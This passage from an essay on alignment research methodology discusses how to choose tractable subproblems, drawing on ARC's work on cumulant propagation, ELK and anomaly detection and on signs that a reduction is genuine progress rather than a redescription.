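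Researchers can also repair links. *How To Choose A Subproblem* (2026), an essay by a researcher at ARC, discusses machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's advice to start with the tasks most likely to fail per unit of time. By this rule, a task with a 30% chance of failing within a month should come before one with a 60% chance of failing over six months, because an early failure saves more work. The essay objects that this treats one failure as the end of the project and all earlier work as worthless. People on big scientific projects often get around obstacles that looked insurmountable, and what they learned earlier helps.

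However, the same essay makes an exception for ARC, saying that its approach has several points of failure, any of which would be an enormous setback, and that much of the intermediate work would lose its value if the approach failed. ARC therefore largely follows Steinhardt's advice in setting its overall direction. The simple multiplication is too pessimistic for many research projects, but it may not be far off for ARC's.

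### What a good narrower problem looks like

*How To Choose A Subproblem* suggests three ways to narrow a problem: ask a simpler question, study a simpler system, or find out more about how the system behaves. Its main example is adapting ARC's cumulant propagation method to transformers. A researcher could begin by tracking only averages, or by trying a simpler network. They could also measure the cumulants in a transformer, since the method relies on an assumption about their size. That might take ten minutes, and could save weeks of work if the assumption is false.

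The essay warns most strongly against vague problems. Someone working on a vague problem can't tell whether they are making progress, and anyone they ask for help may solve a different one. Problems that are too hard can also use up months, whereas one that is too easy wastes only a day. The best sign that a problem is manageable is having a fairly complete plan for solving it, and the next best is having several plans.

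By these standards, matching sampling on random networks was a very good choice. ELK was less vague than alignment but came without a complete plan. Anomaly detection does worst, since ARC's Mike Winer can't say how it would work. But the essay's advice is about choosing a problem for the next few weeks, and a problem can be ideal for that while contributing little to alignment. The essay describes much of its author's daily work as fact-finding about special cases of toy models of one approach to alignment. Someone that far from the original problem needs a good map back to it, which the essay also recommends.

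The cases suggest several signs that a reduction is real:

- Researchers can reject ideas that used to look promising, and say why. Once Christiano and colleagues had two specific reporters to compare, they could see that better labels alone wouldn't solve ELK.
- People outside the group can score an attempt or find a mistake. Shoup found a gap in a proof that others had trusted for seven years.
- Work on the narrower problem turns up something useful for the broader one. Wang and Zahl needed their solution of the sticky case to prove the full Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions.
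- The remainder consists of problems that somebody can start on separately, as with several of the requirements for a safety case based on debate.

A redescription is harder to recognize, because new terms can feel like new understanding. One warning sign is that old objections still apply after the terms change, which was roughly Shah's challenge to the idea of inaccessible information. Another is that the same hard case keeps coming back. For example, glider guns in the Game of Life and friendly nanobots in the vault are both harmless novelties that an anomaly detector would flag. A third is that the crucial step has a name but no procedure, like "the same reason" in anomaly detection.

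A redescription may still lead to progress, as inaccessible information helped lead to ELK. But nobody can tell in advance which restatements will, and people can spend years on one that won't. *How To Choose A Subproblem* recommends asking other people for a frank opinion. Its author might have lost all of graduate school to a bad problem without a lucky conversation with a postdoc.

Setting a deadline before starting also helps guard against mistaking redescription for progress. Turner wrote that he would become more pessimistic about his own alternative if, within about a year, it hadn't produced experimentally confirmed insights that nobody would have had otherwise. Christiano and colleagues similarly published what they hoped to achieve by the end of 2022, so other people could see that they had fallen short.
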